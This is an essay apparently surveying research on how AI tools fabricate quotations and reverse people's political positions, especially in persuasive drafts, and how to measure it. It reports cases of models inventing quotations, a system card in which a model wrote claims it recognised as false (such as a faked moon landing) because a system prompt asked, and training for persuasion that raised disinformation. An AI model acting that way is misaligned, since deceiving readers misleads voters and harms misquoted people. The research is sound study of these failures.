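
In May 2026 The New York Times reported that Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about what AI is doing to people's sense of reality, contained quotations that were invented or credited to the wrong people. The false quotations seem to have got into the book in more than one way. Rosenbaum had used AI tools in his research and his editing, and the 26 quotations that failed his own check included some that he says AI had "fixed".

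Misquotations introduced by AI editing are particularly hard to catch, because a writer can check a quotation carefully in the first draft and still publish a false one. Each round of editing can change the wording, and a changed word inside quotation marks looks like any other correction in a manuscript with thousands of them. It is therefore safest to check quotations against the original sources after all other editing is finished.

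### Quotations made to fit

In two cases from 2024, the quotations seem to have been entirely invented. A reporter new to journalism used AI to help write his articles for the Cody Enterprise, a small newspaper in Wyoming. CJ Baker, a reporter at the rival Powell Tribune, thought the articles' quotations from the state's governor and a local prosecutor seemed slightly off. Then an article about a parade ended with an explanation of how to structure a news story, evidently left over from the AI's output. Baker contacted people who had been quoted, and several said they had never said the words or had never spoken to the Enterprise reporter. The reporter resigned, and the newspaper's editor apologised for failing to catch the quotations.

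News stories often quote an official, and at the Enterprise the AI tool made up the quotation. Discovering this kind of fabrication can depend a lot on luck. If the reporter had deleted one stray paragraph from the parade article, Baker might have kept believing that the governor's odd-sounding quotations were real.

The other case is an advertisement, the only one of these cases whose whole purpose was to persuade. In August 2024 the film company Lionsgate released a trailer for Francis Ford Coppola's *Megalopolis* that opened with harsh remarks attributed to famous critics about his earlier films, including *The Godfather*. The trailer used them to suggest that critics had been wrong about Coppola before and would be wrong again. Film writers looked up the original reviews and couldn't find the remarks. Lionsgate withdrew the trailer the same day and apologised. Variety reported that a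 marketing consultant had supplied the quotations, which an AI tool had generated, and that nobody had checked them properly.

The trailer was meant to quote hostile reviews of Coppola's films, but the real reviews weren't hostile enough. It quoted Pauline Kael attacking *The Godfather*, which she had admired. It also quoted a line that Roger Ebert did write, but about *Batman*, which Coppola didn't make. The trailer therefore contained invented words, real words moved to another subject, and a reversal of a critic's opinion. One might fear the same from an op-ed whose argument depended on Ruiz's support. But this is one trailer, and it doesn't show that AI-written advertisements often misquote people.

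### Why cases don't give a rate

The number of known cases depends on how often people notice false quotations as well as how often models produce them. If a fraction d of false quotations comes to light, then n known cases imply about n/d in total. Six known cases would mean 12 in total if half come to light, and 6,000 if one in a thousand does. Nobody knows d, and it surely varies widely. Shambaugh read the article about himself within hours, but a shopkeeper whose name appears under an invented testimonial in another town may never see it.

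The known cases are also unrepresentative. Nearly all come from journalism and publishing, where a false quotation is a scandal and competitors are eager to report it. Newspapers also publish corrections, unlike campaign leaflets. Speakers are more likely to complain about a quotation that embarrasses them than about one that flatters them or says what they would have said anyway. Invented quotations of the latter kinds could therefore be common in op-eds without anyone reporting them.

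These cases don't show whether human checking works, because they include only the false quotations that got past it. The editors at these publications may have caught many others, or none.

For the same reason, the run of cases in 2026 doesn't show that models have become worse at quoting. AI use in the opinion pages of three large newspapers rose 25-fold in three years, so the number of false quotations could have risen sharply even if the error rate had fallen by 90%. Reporters have also learned to look for false quotations, and after the first few scandals, an editor who received a complaint about a strange quotation would know to ask whether AI was used.

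## Whether models reverse people's positions

The remark that The New York Times printed as Poilievre's at least summarized his views. In *AI Hallucinated Me. If You Are a Writer, It May Hallucinate You*, the libel lawyer Mark Sableman (2026) reports a false quotation attributed to him that contradicted what he knows about his field. The quotation, about how much checking a publisher has to do, appeared in an online article about a celebrity's libel case. An AI tool had evidently written the article to attract clicks.

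Sableman declines to reprint the quotation, but he explains what was wrong with it. It supported the article's theme that people sued for libel can win only if they laboriously verified everything they published. A celebrity who sues usually has to meet the same actual-malice standard as Senator Ruiz, so a publisher who merely forgot to check something should win, though a lay person might well expect otherwise. Sableman reasonably worries that nobody would hire a media lawyer who got this wrong.

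He suspects that the model learned his name from his real articles and then made up a line to fit the theme, which the prompt may have set. He never saw the prompt, so this is an inference, but it fits the way models continue a text. For a while the site also attributed a second invented quotation to him, which he concedes was closer to what he has written.

Other published complaints are weaker evidence of reversal. In September 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American group that campaigns for civil liberties online, described six invented quotations that four websites had credited to its staff, including one employee who didn't exist. It identified only one quotation as contrary to its views, a statement in a WebProNews article that was "not at all in line with EFF's stance". In June 2026 EFF listed six more imaginary employees whom a single news site had quoted, but didn't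 report that any of them had contradicted its positions.

EFF objected to the quotations because they were fabricated, though, and had no particular reason to sort them by whether it agreed with them. Some may have sounded like the group. The site WinBuzzer credited two quotations to different staff members, and both contained the phrase "get-out-of-jail-free card", which a digital rights campaigner might well use.

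### Where parties stand

Researchers have mostly studied reversed positions without quotations, by asking a model where a political party stands and comparing the answer with the party's own. Germany is convenient for this because parties there state their positions for the Wahl-O-Mat, an online tool that a public agency runs before major elections. Each party marks a few dozen policy statements as "agree", "disagree" or "neutral".

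Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, used those answers to check two AI tools presented to voters as sources of neutral information before the 2025 federal election. Both tools retrieved passages from party manifestos before answering. The researchers asked each tool for five parties' positions on each of 38 statements. They asked every question twice, once with "neutral" as an option and once asking only whether the party agreed or not, for a total of 380 answers per tool.

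Wahl.Chat, which ran on an OpenAI model, departed from the party's own answer 25% of the time. In 21 of its 380 answers (5.53%), or a little over a fifth of its errors, it gave the opposite position. In the other errors, it called a party neutral when the party had taken a side, or assigned a side to a neutral party. Reversals were most common for the centre-right CDU and the liberal FDP, at 7.9% each.

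The other tool, WAHLWEISE, departed from the parties' answers 54% of the time. Some of these departures reflected caution, because Dormuth and colleagues counted refusals and complaints of missing context as "neutral". But its answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. In 99 of the 190 combinations of party and statement, WAHLWEISE reported that the party opposed the statement when asked for a yes or no, but had reported neutrality (84) or agreement (15) when "neutral" was an option. In each of those 15, at least one of the two answers was wrong, and unless the party was neutral, one of them reversed the party's position.

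One of WAHLWEISE's errors concerned military aid to Ukraine. The SPD, which led the government at the time, supported continued aid in its manifesto. In response to the yes-or-no question, WAHLWEISE said the SPD did not agree and gave as the reason that the party took no clear position. It made this mistake even though it had the manifestos to draw on.

These results cover two products over a few days in February 2025, and Wahl.Chat's answers sometimes changed within that time. When asked whether the Greens wanted to scrap higher European tariffs on Chinese electric cars, it inferred that they probably opposed doing so. Two days later it gave a better answer, saying that its materials contained no explicit position.

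*From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models without giving them any documents. It asked them for 4,788 positions that 64 German parties had taken in the four federal elections from 2013 to 2025. The two best models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o Mini, got 67.1% right. Always answering "agree" would have scored 47.5%. Many of the parties are tiny, so this was a hard test.

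Dalerci and colleagues don't report how many of the errors were reversals, but their figures give a rough idea of how bad it could be. The parties were neutral on 12.8% of the statements. A model that never answered "neutral" would get all of those wrong, and every other error it made would be a reversal. At the best models' accuracy, the share of all answers that were reversals would be

100% − 67.1% − 12.8% = 20.1%

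That would be about three-fifths of the errors. A model that answered "neutral" whenever it was unsure would produce far fewer reversals. But a neutral answer isn't much help in an op-ed, where a writer usually names a senator because she has taken a side.

Models answer questions about political parties' positions better when they are given the right text. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash short passages explaining the views of German and Dutch parties, then asked where a party stood on an issue. Three smaller models judged whether the answers were faithful to the passage, neutral in tone and suitably confident. With clear passages about German parties, the average score was 97%. It fell to 86% when the researchers removed the relevant passage, 85% when they made it vague and 80% when they added another that contradicted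 it.

When the passage was missing, GPT-5.4 always declined to give a position. Claude and Qwen nearly always acknowledged that it was missing but often answered from memory anyway. Claude's answers from memory matched the party's real stance 93% of the time, and Qwen's matched 79% of the time. These rates are much better than 67%, probably because the parties were prominent and the election was recent. The answers that didn't match could be reversals or milder mistakes.

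Peters and colleagues also found that models softened what parties had said, GPT-5.4 most of all. The right-wing AfD lost the most rhetoric, and its results improved the most when the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A". A softened position is still on the correct side of the issue, but it can understate how strongly a person objects, as when a politician who called a bill a disgrace is reported as having concerns. The judges agreed with one another less about softening than about other faults of tone, so the exact amounts are uncertain.

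Tests of voting advice have had more publicity, but they are weaker evidence that models reverse people's positions. *AP warns* (2025), by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes a comparison of four chatbots with two established voting tools before that year's election. Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) identifies the chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok. The chatbots' first choice was either PVV, on the far right, or GroenLinks-PvdA, on the left, in over 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. They almost never chose some other parties, including the Christian Democrats, even when the views in the prompt exactly matched the party's.

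A chatbot could do this and still describe the Christian Democrats accurately when asked about them, because matching a set of views to a party is a different task from describing a party's views.

In the most recent German test, *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the opinions of 6,022 voters on taxes, immigration and climate change, and asked which party each should support. Just under 70% of its recommendations matched those of a formula that used experts' ratings of the parties. Gemini recommended the AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and it hardly ever recommended Die Linke or BSW, two smaller parties. Here too, the recommendations alone don't show whether Gemini placed some parties wrongly or weighed the three issues differently from the formula.

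### Politicians who disagree with their parties

An individual politician's views are harder to describe than a party's, because politicians can disagree with their own party. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had four openly available models play 710 members of the European Parliament and vote on 47 proposals from 2024. The prompts gave details such as the member's name, country and party, along with speeches about the proposal with the names of politicians and parties removed.

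They compared the simulated votes with 27,770 real ones. The best model scored 0.793 on weighted F1, a measure out of 1 that balances missed votes against false alarms for each kind of vote. Predicting a vote in favour every time would have scored 0.666, because members supported most proposals.

Given only a member's name, a smaller model scored 0.681, barely better than always predicting a vote in favour. Most of the improvement came from adding the national party, which raised the score to 0.722. Adding all the remaining details raised it only to 0.728. The best model usually got the overall position of centre-left and progressive groups right, and Kreutner and colleagues infer that most of its mistakes there concerned members who, like Ruiz, had voted against their group.

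Votes within national parties varied nearly as much in the simulation as in reality, with a median variance of 0.11 compared with 0.13. However, a model can still misidentify which members rebel even when it gets the number of rebels about right.

Kreutner and colleagues also warn that the models sometimes used real facts from a politician's life to write plausible arguments for a position the politician had not taken. In a persuasive draft, such an argument would be much more convincing than a bare claim about the politician's vote. For example, a paragraph about Ruiz's childhood on a farm could make her imaginary support for the mileage charge seem to come from experience.

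Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction*, asked GPT-5 to place 225 Swiss members of parliament on a left–right scale and compared its placements with scores calculated from the members' votes. GPT-5's placements were off by 0.75 on average, compared with 0.30 when every member was given their party's average score and 2.29 when everyone was given the average of the whole chamber.

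The comparison with the party averages isn't quite fair to GPT-5, so it doesn't show that the model would have done better to rely on party stereotypes. The researchers calculated those averages from the real votes, whereas GPT-5 had to work out where the parties stood as well as where each member stood within them. The errors of their best system are more informative. That system, which also gave the model information about each member's committees and affiliations, placed the Greens too far left, in line with the party's reputation, although they had often voted nearer the centre in that parliament. It also placed the Social Democrats too far right and captured the differences among them poorly.

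Some evidence points the other way. Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, asked a model to compare US senators two at a time, for example on which of them more strongly supported gun control. They turned the answers into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model, a method also used to rank chess players. If θᵢ and θⱼ are two senators' positions on the scale, the chance that the model picks senator i is

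P(i over j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

The scales for gun control and abortion predicted senators' votes better than general ideology alone did. The model had therefore learned something about senators' positions on particular issues, beyond how liberal or conservative they were. However, US senators are unusually well documented, and models have probably learned less about the positions of state legislators or town council members.

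### How an opponent becomes a supporter

Suppose that nine in ten of the senators in Ruiz's party backed the mileage charge, and that somebody has only a vague report that she criticised it. Suppose also that such a report is four times as likely if she opposed the charge as if she supported it. The odds that she supported it are then

9/1 × 1/4 = 9/4

which is a probability of about 69%. A transcript of her speech would overwhelm the party's record, but a vague report doesn't. Language models don't do this sum explicitly, but training on text in which party and position usually go together could have much the same effect. It is a sensible way to guess how a senator will vote and a bad way to report what she thinks.

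This party stereotype has the most evidence of the possible causes of inversion. Party labels improved the simulated votes in the European Parliament, and many of the remaining errors involved dissenters. Changing the labels also changed some answers in the experiments by Peters and colleagues, although they inferred the influence of models' prior beliefs about parties rather than measuring those beliefs directly. The stereotype doesn't fully explain the models' answers, because a model that had information only about each senator's general leaning couldn't have produced the senators' scales.

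WAHLWEISE's mistakes suggest a simpler cause, that it treats silence as opposition. The CDU had told the Wahl-O-Mat that it was neutral on a proposal to restrict strikes in critical infrastructure. Asked for a yes or no, WAHLWEISE replied that the party disagreed, on the grounds that there was no indication it wanted such a restriction. A user who asks whether Ruiz wants to keep the fuel tax might get a confident "no", even though she has never spoken about it. The large swing between the two wordings supports this explanation, at least for that tool.

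A model can also reverse a person's position by dropping one small word, such as the "not" in a news report that Ruiz "did not vote for the charge". None of these studies tests negation separately, but one of Wahl.Chat's reversals looks like a related mistake. The FDP agreed with the Wahl-O-Mat statement that new heating systems should be *allowed* to run entirely on fossil fuels. Wahl.Chat answered that the FDP might oppose the *exclusive use* of fossil fuels, because it favoured modern, climate-friendly technology. A party can want people to be allowed to buy a gas boiler without wanting everyone to have one. Dormuth and colleagues don't analyse the example this way, and the tool may instead have relied on the manifesto's general themes.

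A model's memory can go out of date just as a source can, for example if Ruiz switched to supporting the charge after the model's training ended. Atkinson and Saproza point out that a model without a search tool will miss promises that parties make during a campaign, and Peters and colleagues raise the same concern. Neither team tested this. Outdated information may explain why the Swiss Greens were misplaced, since their reputation for being further left didn't match how they were voting, but a stereotype could equally explain it. A test to separate the two explanations would need politicians who changed their positions on known dates, some before and some after the model's training ended.

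These studies also don't test whether models confuse people with the same name. If a city councillor also called Ana Ruiz campaigned for the mileage charge, a model might attribute the councillor's opinion to the senator. Models do combine details from different academic papers into one invented reference, so this mistake seems likely enough to be worth testing, particularly for people with common names and little written about them.

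A false source can lead a model to reverse someone's position even when the model's training might have supplied the correct one. In one condition, Peters and colleagues replaced a party's passage with the position of its most distant ideological opponent. The models were free to draw on their training, but their scores stayed within about a percentage point of the scores for accurate passages, which means that they mostly reported the false position as the party's own. The benchmark rightly counts this as faithful to the text, but a campaigner who pastes in a leaflet falsely claiming that Ruiz backs the charge will probably get an op-ed that repeats the claim.

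It is different when a draft bends an accurate source to fit its argument, as the op-ed does by quoting only Ruiz's first sentence, because the fault is then in the draft. Sableman's false quotation and the film trailer's reversal of Pauline Kael's review also suited the arguments around them, but both were invented without starting from a source. Slightly more systematic evidence comes from the European Parliament. When Kreutner and colleagues replaced the speeches about each proposal with speeches arguing the opposite, one model's score fell from 0.772 to 0.753, and the votes it assigned to members of groups at the political edges changed most. The surrounding argument therefore had some effect on the positions the model gave to real people, even though nobody had asked it to persuade anyone.

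All these experiments asked for a position, a vote or a recommendation. Nobody seems to have asked models for op-eds that would benefit from a dissenting politician's support and then counted how often the drafts claimed that support. Such a test would come closest to what might happen to Ruiz, and it would need politicians whose dissent is on record, including some who are not famous.

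## Whether persuasion lowers accuracy and whether readers notice

Chatbots may be less accurate when someone wants an op-ed that readers will agree with than when someone mostly wants to know what happened in the news. If so, the error rates from news tests understate the problem in persuasive drafts, and companies have a reason to treat those drafts more strictly. Leaving responsibility with the writer also works much better if somebody notices a false quotation before it does damage. Studies of persuasion give some reason to expect more errors, though none of them counts misattributions. The evidence on whether readers notice errors is more discouraging.

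### Persuading with more claims

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss politics with one of 19 models. They instructed each model to move the participant towards a set position on one of 707 issues, and participants rated their agreement with that position before and after the conversation. A model with web search scored the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from the conversations on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores closely tracked those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of claims.

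Most claims were accurate, with 81% scoring above 50, but several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The most persuasive of the eight strategies tested was prompting the model to present plenty of high-quality facts and evidence. This shifted opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for simply prompting the model to be as persuasive as possible. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this strategy, compared with 78% under the others. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

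Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training would do. They would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 and 16.0% across the study. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation is then roughly

22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6, against 5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9

The conversations contain about seven times as many wrong claims, because they contain four times as many claims and each is nearly twice as likely to be wrong.

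More persuasive models aren't always less accurate. Among open models that the researchers had trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations raised the share of their claims that were accurate by 4.9 percentage points, without noticeably changing how persuasive the models were. The number of claims seems to matter most for persuasion, since it explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. Perhaps a model that has to supply many facts runs out of those it can state reliably and adds less reliable ones.

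The false claims may be a by-product rather than what persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for this. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found that conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. They also told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, which didn't significantly increase its persuasiveness. This second result is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

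This is mildly good news for anyone who wants to require sources, because a draft limited to true claims might be almost as persuasive. The reasoning applies less well to endorsements, though. A writer can usually replace a false statistic about road repairs with a true one, but can't do the same with an invented endorsement from Ruiz, because no real one exists.

The study also lacks a neutral comparison. The researchers only checked claims from models that had been told to persuade, so the results show that more persuasive set-ups were often less accurate, but not that an op-ed contains more errors than a plain summary of the same issue. The models are also old, and AI has become more persuasive since. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

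### Training models to win

Companies may also train models on what wins customers or votes. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, and GPT-4o-mini, playing an audience of 20 characters, chose between them. One training method had the model imitate the winning text. Another also had it predict what the audience members thought of each text. GPT-4o then checked the results for false or harmful content.

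The trained models won up to 57.5% of their contests against the untrained versions. Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The share of campaign statements containing disinformation rose from 5.7% to as much as 7.2% for Qwen and from 5.1% to 6.4% for Llama.

El and Zou mostly emphasise relative increases, which sound more alarming than the absolute rates. In their largest increase, 188.6%, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In Llama's posts, it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. In one set of sales pitches, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, or about five more pitches in 1,024, while its share of wins barely moved from 50%.

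A simulated audience's preferences may differ from people's, but in the one check with people, participants also preferred a trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

The false details were small and specific. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material, and one post raised a bombing's death toll from at least 78 to 80. Such details are easy to overlook, and so are invented quotations. In the campaign task, which used the biographies of real congressional candidates, the untrained model had a candidate call himself a defender of the Constitution, while the trained versions had him accuse the "radical progressive left" of attacking it. El and Zou classed this as populism, but if the candidate had never talked that way, it was also misattribution.

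These experiments rewarded only winning, so they show what can happen when there is no penalty for unsupported quotations. They provide little evidence about what happens when a developer adds such a penalty.

### Going along with a falsehood

A model may also write claims that it can identify as false because it was instructed to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports results on MASK. This test elicits a model's beliefs, then measures whether the model contradicts them under pressure from a user or a system prompt. On 904 prompts, Mythos 5.1 stayed consistent with its beliefs less often than other Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview.

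The decline occurred because the model followed system prompts more readily. For instance, it wrote that the moon landing was faked and that aliens built the pyramids. Its reasoning identified such claims as false, but it complied, partly because it classed the requests as "low-harm".

A line in which Ruiz backs a mileage charge sounds much more harmless than a conspiracy theory, so a model could easily make the same judgement about it. But the line would probably do more damage, because many voters could believe it, while hardly anybody will change their mind about the moon landing. This weakness matters most in products such as campaign software, whose makers write their own system prompts.

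This doesn't mean Mythos 5.1 misleads its own users more. In a separate audit using simulated conversations, Anthropic found it somewhat more honest than earlier models. It was significantly less likely to misreport the contents of files and earlier messages, which is encouraging for a writer who pastes in Ruiz's speech. Anthropic has since replaced the model, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

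### More authorities, real or not

None of this work measures whether persuasive text quotes real people and represents their views accurately. A false quotation from a senator would count the same as a false claim about road repairs, and the checkers might not catch the quotation. The closest evidence is a small preliminary study of propaganda that Alvestad, Põldvere and colleagues report in *Fakespeak in the Age of Large Language Models*. They gave five chatbots, including ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek, 19 misleading articles by human writers and asked for more persuasive versions. The 95 new articles contained more loaded language, appeals to fear and appeals to authority (references to sources of information).

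The new articles averaged about 440 words, against 465 for the originals, so length doesn't explain the increase. However, only one person labelled the techniques, and Alvestad and colleagues didn't check whether the cited authorities existed or had said what the articles claimed.

When asked for a more persuasive draft, an AI therefore probably makes more claims and cites more named authorities. If each authority is as likely to be misquoted as before, the number of misquotations rises in proportion. It is not known whether each authority also becomes more likely to be misquoted, but the falling accuracy of the information-heavy conversations is a reason to suspect so.

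### Whether readers can tell

*Question Time* is a BBC programme in which audience members put questions to a panel of politicians and other well-known people. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, used 520 answers that 112 panellists gave on the show in 2020 and 2021. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo answer the same questions while imitating each panellist. The prompt contained the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article and asked for about 200 words in a conversational style.

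In June 2024, a representative sample of 948 British adults rated the answers. The researchers told them the material came from *Question Time*, but not that a model had written some of it. One group saw a question, a name and a single answer. Another saw the real answer and the imitation side by side. A third saw one answer with a short biography of the speaker, and the researchers sometimes put a real answer under the wrong person's name.

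Participants used a five-point scale, which the table converts to run from −2 to 2. The averages come from an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2024).

| What participants saw | Rating | Real answer | Imitation | Real answer, wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and one answer | Authenticity | 0.47 | 0.95 | not tested |
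| Name and one answer | Relevance | 0.22 | 1.18 | not tested |
| Name and one answer | Coherence | 0.15 | 1.13 | not tested |
| Name, biography and one answer | Authenticity | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.09 |

Participants rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers, and as far more relevant and coherent. When they could compare the two directly, they still rated the imitations as slightly more authentic, by an average of 0.20 on a scale where 0 meant no difference. They gave lower scores to real answers under the wrong name, so they had some sense of who would say what. But even those answers scored slightly above the midpoint on average, so readers were closer to undecided than suspicious about them.

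Herbold told 404 Media in *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures* that the comparison of coherence was "a bit unfair", because the panellists were speaking unprepared on television. Politicians' spoken remarks look untidy in print, and a fluent invention may look more like what people expect of a quotation. The same problem would arise in an op-ed that placed an invented line beside a transcript of Ruiz's speech.

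The participants seem to have missed clues that some answers were imitations. The panellists used phrases such as "I think" about five times as often as the model did, and the model repeated far more of the words in the question. A program that Herbold and colleagues tried could tell real answers from imitations 89% of the time. In seven of the 248 comments left at the end, participants said they had suspected AI because the answers were so coherent.

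### When the imitation takes another side

An imitation can sound right and still misstate the person's view. Participants judged 255 of the 520 pairs to differ in content. The researchers read 50 of those and found 13 in which the model and the panellist took different stances. Applied to all the pairs, that gives

255/520 × 13/50 ≈ 13%

The sample is small, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 19%, and a different stance isn't always the opposite one. Still, nobody had asked the model to change anyone's position. Imitations that departed from what the person had said also seemed about as authentic as those that stayed close to it. This finding matters more for misstated views than the average ratings do, because it suggests that readers can't rely much on whether a text sounds genuine to detect them.

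Knowing the speaker might help readers tell real answers from imitations, but the study doesn't settle this. Participants who were fairly familiar with the person gave the imitations an average of 0.80 for authenticity and the real answers 0.49. With only 60 and 48 ratings, the difference could be chance. The University of Passau, where the researchers work, later reported that Andy Burnham was an exception, as his real answers seemed more authentic than the imitations. The study included fewer than five answers per speaker on average, so a few exceptions would be likely even if no politician were harder to imitate than the others.

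A single sentence in an op-ed also gives readers less to judge than these 200-word answers did, which probably makes an invention harder to spot. But an op-ed reader can look up a quotation, and these participants had no reason to. The researchers defined authenticity partly as whether the person *could* have said something, so a high rating doesn't always mean the participant believed the person had said it. The model was also not told to argue for a particular position. An endorsement that contradicted what people knew about Ruiz might raise more suspicion than these answers did.

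Even with those limits, counting on readers to catch false quotations would be unwise, so any effective check has to happen before publication. Unlike most newspaper readers, the people who judged these answers were reading attentively and had been asked about authenticity.

### What a senator's name adds

Experiments from before chatbots suggest that people care what an endorser thinks, so a false endorsement can do harm. David Broockman and Daniel Butler (2017) worked with American state legislators who sent constituents letters stating their positions on various issues. In later surveys, constituents had often moved towards the legislator's position, even when the letter gave hardly any reasons for it. These were real voters hearing from their own representatives, so the result applies quite directly to Ruiz and the farmers who elected her.

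An invented position can also have this effect. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave students descriptions of welfare programmes and invented information about which party supported each one. Liberal students favoured even a harsh programme if they believed Democrats backed it, and conservative students favoured even a generous one if they believed Republicans did. The students generally denied that the party's position had influenced them. A reader misled by an invented endorsement may likewise not know how much it influenced them.

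Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) came even closer to testing position inversion. They chose issues on which Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions at different times, so they could truthfully attribute either position to him. Many Republicans moved towards whichever position they read he held. Trump is an unusually prominent leader, and a state senator would surely have less influence. An endorsement can also repel people who dislike the endorser, so a false one could drive away some of Ruiz's supporters without winning any for the mileage charge.

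### Whether a correction undoes the damage

When Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, participants generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts were unwelcome. The study found almost no sign of corrections strengthening false beliefs, an effect that some early research had seemed to show.

However, correcting a false belief doesn't always undo its effects. In *Belief Echoes* (2016), the political scientist Emily Thorson found that false negative information about a politician still lowered people's opinion of the politician after they had accepted a correction. Briony Swire and colleagues (2017) tested false statements that Trump had made as a candidate. Corrections reduced belief in the statements, including among his supporters, but hardly changed how those supporters intended to vote. If Ruiz's voters have begun to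 think of her as two-faced, a correction may not fully restore their trust, even if it convinces them that she never made the remark.

A correction also has to reach the people who saw the error. Suppose it reaches a share s of them and removes a fraction k of the effect on each. The share of the total effect that remains is

1 − sk

If a correction reaches 30% of the op-ed's readers and removes 80% of the effect on each, 76% of the total effect remains. Even a perfect correction would leave 70%. In this example, a newspaper would do more good by showing the correction to more readers than by wording it better.

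Waiting for the effect to fade is a poor alternative when an election is a week away. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of participants' conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. Those conversations lasted several minutes. An op-ed would have a smaller initial effect, which might fade faster.

None of these experiments gave people a false endorsement and then corrected it. Such a correction might work unusually well, because Ruiz is the best authority on her own views and her denial removes the reason for following her. But someone who read the op-ed because of her name may have found its other arguments convincing, and her denial would give them no reason to abandon those.

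## How to measure misattribution in persuasive drafts

Researchers have already built several measures of whether a text is faithful to its sources, and these provide most of the tools needed to count false quotations and reversed positions in persuasive drafts. Each would catch only some of the ways an op-ed can misrepresent Senator Ruiz, so a good test has to combine them.

### Comparing the words

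The simplest check is whether the quoted words appear in the source. Requiring an exact match is too strict, because a genuine quotation can fail over a curly apostrophe. In their test of clinical answers, Zhang and colleagues also accept "normalized" matches, which ignore capitalization and small differences in symbols, and "elided" matches, which allow an ellipsis in the middle. Allowing an ellipsis follows the ordinary convention for trimming quotations, but a trimmed quotation can still reverse the speaker's meaning. "People who drive more should pay more for the roads … far from town" uses only Ruiz's words, in their original order, but makes her seem to demand money from the farmers she was defending.

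Looser matching is riskier still. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) includes code that scores how similar a quotation is to a source passage:

similarity = 2M / T

Here M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in both texts. The code labels a score of 0.8 or more "exact" and a score from 0.5 up to 0.8 "partial". Suppose a draft quotes Ruiz as saying, "People who drive more should not pay more for the roads." The added "not" reverses her real sentence, but all 52 of its characters still match, so the similarity is 2 × 52 / (52 + 56), or about 0.96, and the code would label the quotation "exact". The code also compares each quotation with the whole passage, which lowers the scores of short quotations. Ruiz's real first sentence scores only about 0.54 against her full two-sentence speech, so the code labels it "partial", the label meant for paraphrases.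 Loose matching is useful for finding the nearest real sentence, but a person should then check what differs.

### Checking whether a source supports a claim

Human raters can catch errors that a text search can't. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose a test called "Attributable to Identified Sources" (AIS). A rater reads a source P and a statement s, then decides whether it is fair to say "According to P, s". Raters interpret the statement in context, so they read "She backs it" as "Senator Ruiz backs the mileage charge", which her speech doesn't support.

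The raters judged each summary as a whole, because two accurate statements can mislead when combined. Raters also need to judge the whole op-ed when it quotes only Ruiz's first sentence.

Pairs of trained raters agreed 88% to 92% of the time on whether a source supported a text. Two of the researchers rated a small sample as experts, and the trained raters agreed with them somewhat less often (86% of the time for summaries and 78% for answers to questions). The raters tended to be more lenient than the researchers. Experienced raters took almost four and a half minutes per summary. At that pace, having five people rate each of 1,000 op-eds would take more than 360 hours of work.

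AIS measures whether a source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. News highlights written by journalists passed only 54% of the time, compared with 87% or more for three summarising programs, presumably because journalists add things they know from elsewhere. A false quotation would pass if the source were a satire page that printed it. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures.

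Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automate a similar judgement in a benchmark called ALCE. A second model, φ, outputs 1 if a passage implies a statement and 0 if it doesn't. For a statement s that cites the passages C,

citation recall = 1 if φ(C, s) = 1, and 0 otherwise

Citation precision looks for citations that add nothing. A citation c is irrelevant if

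φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

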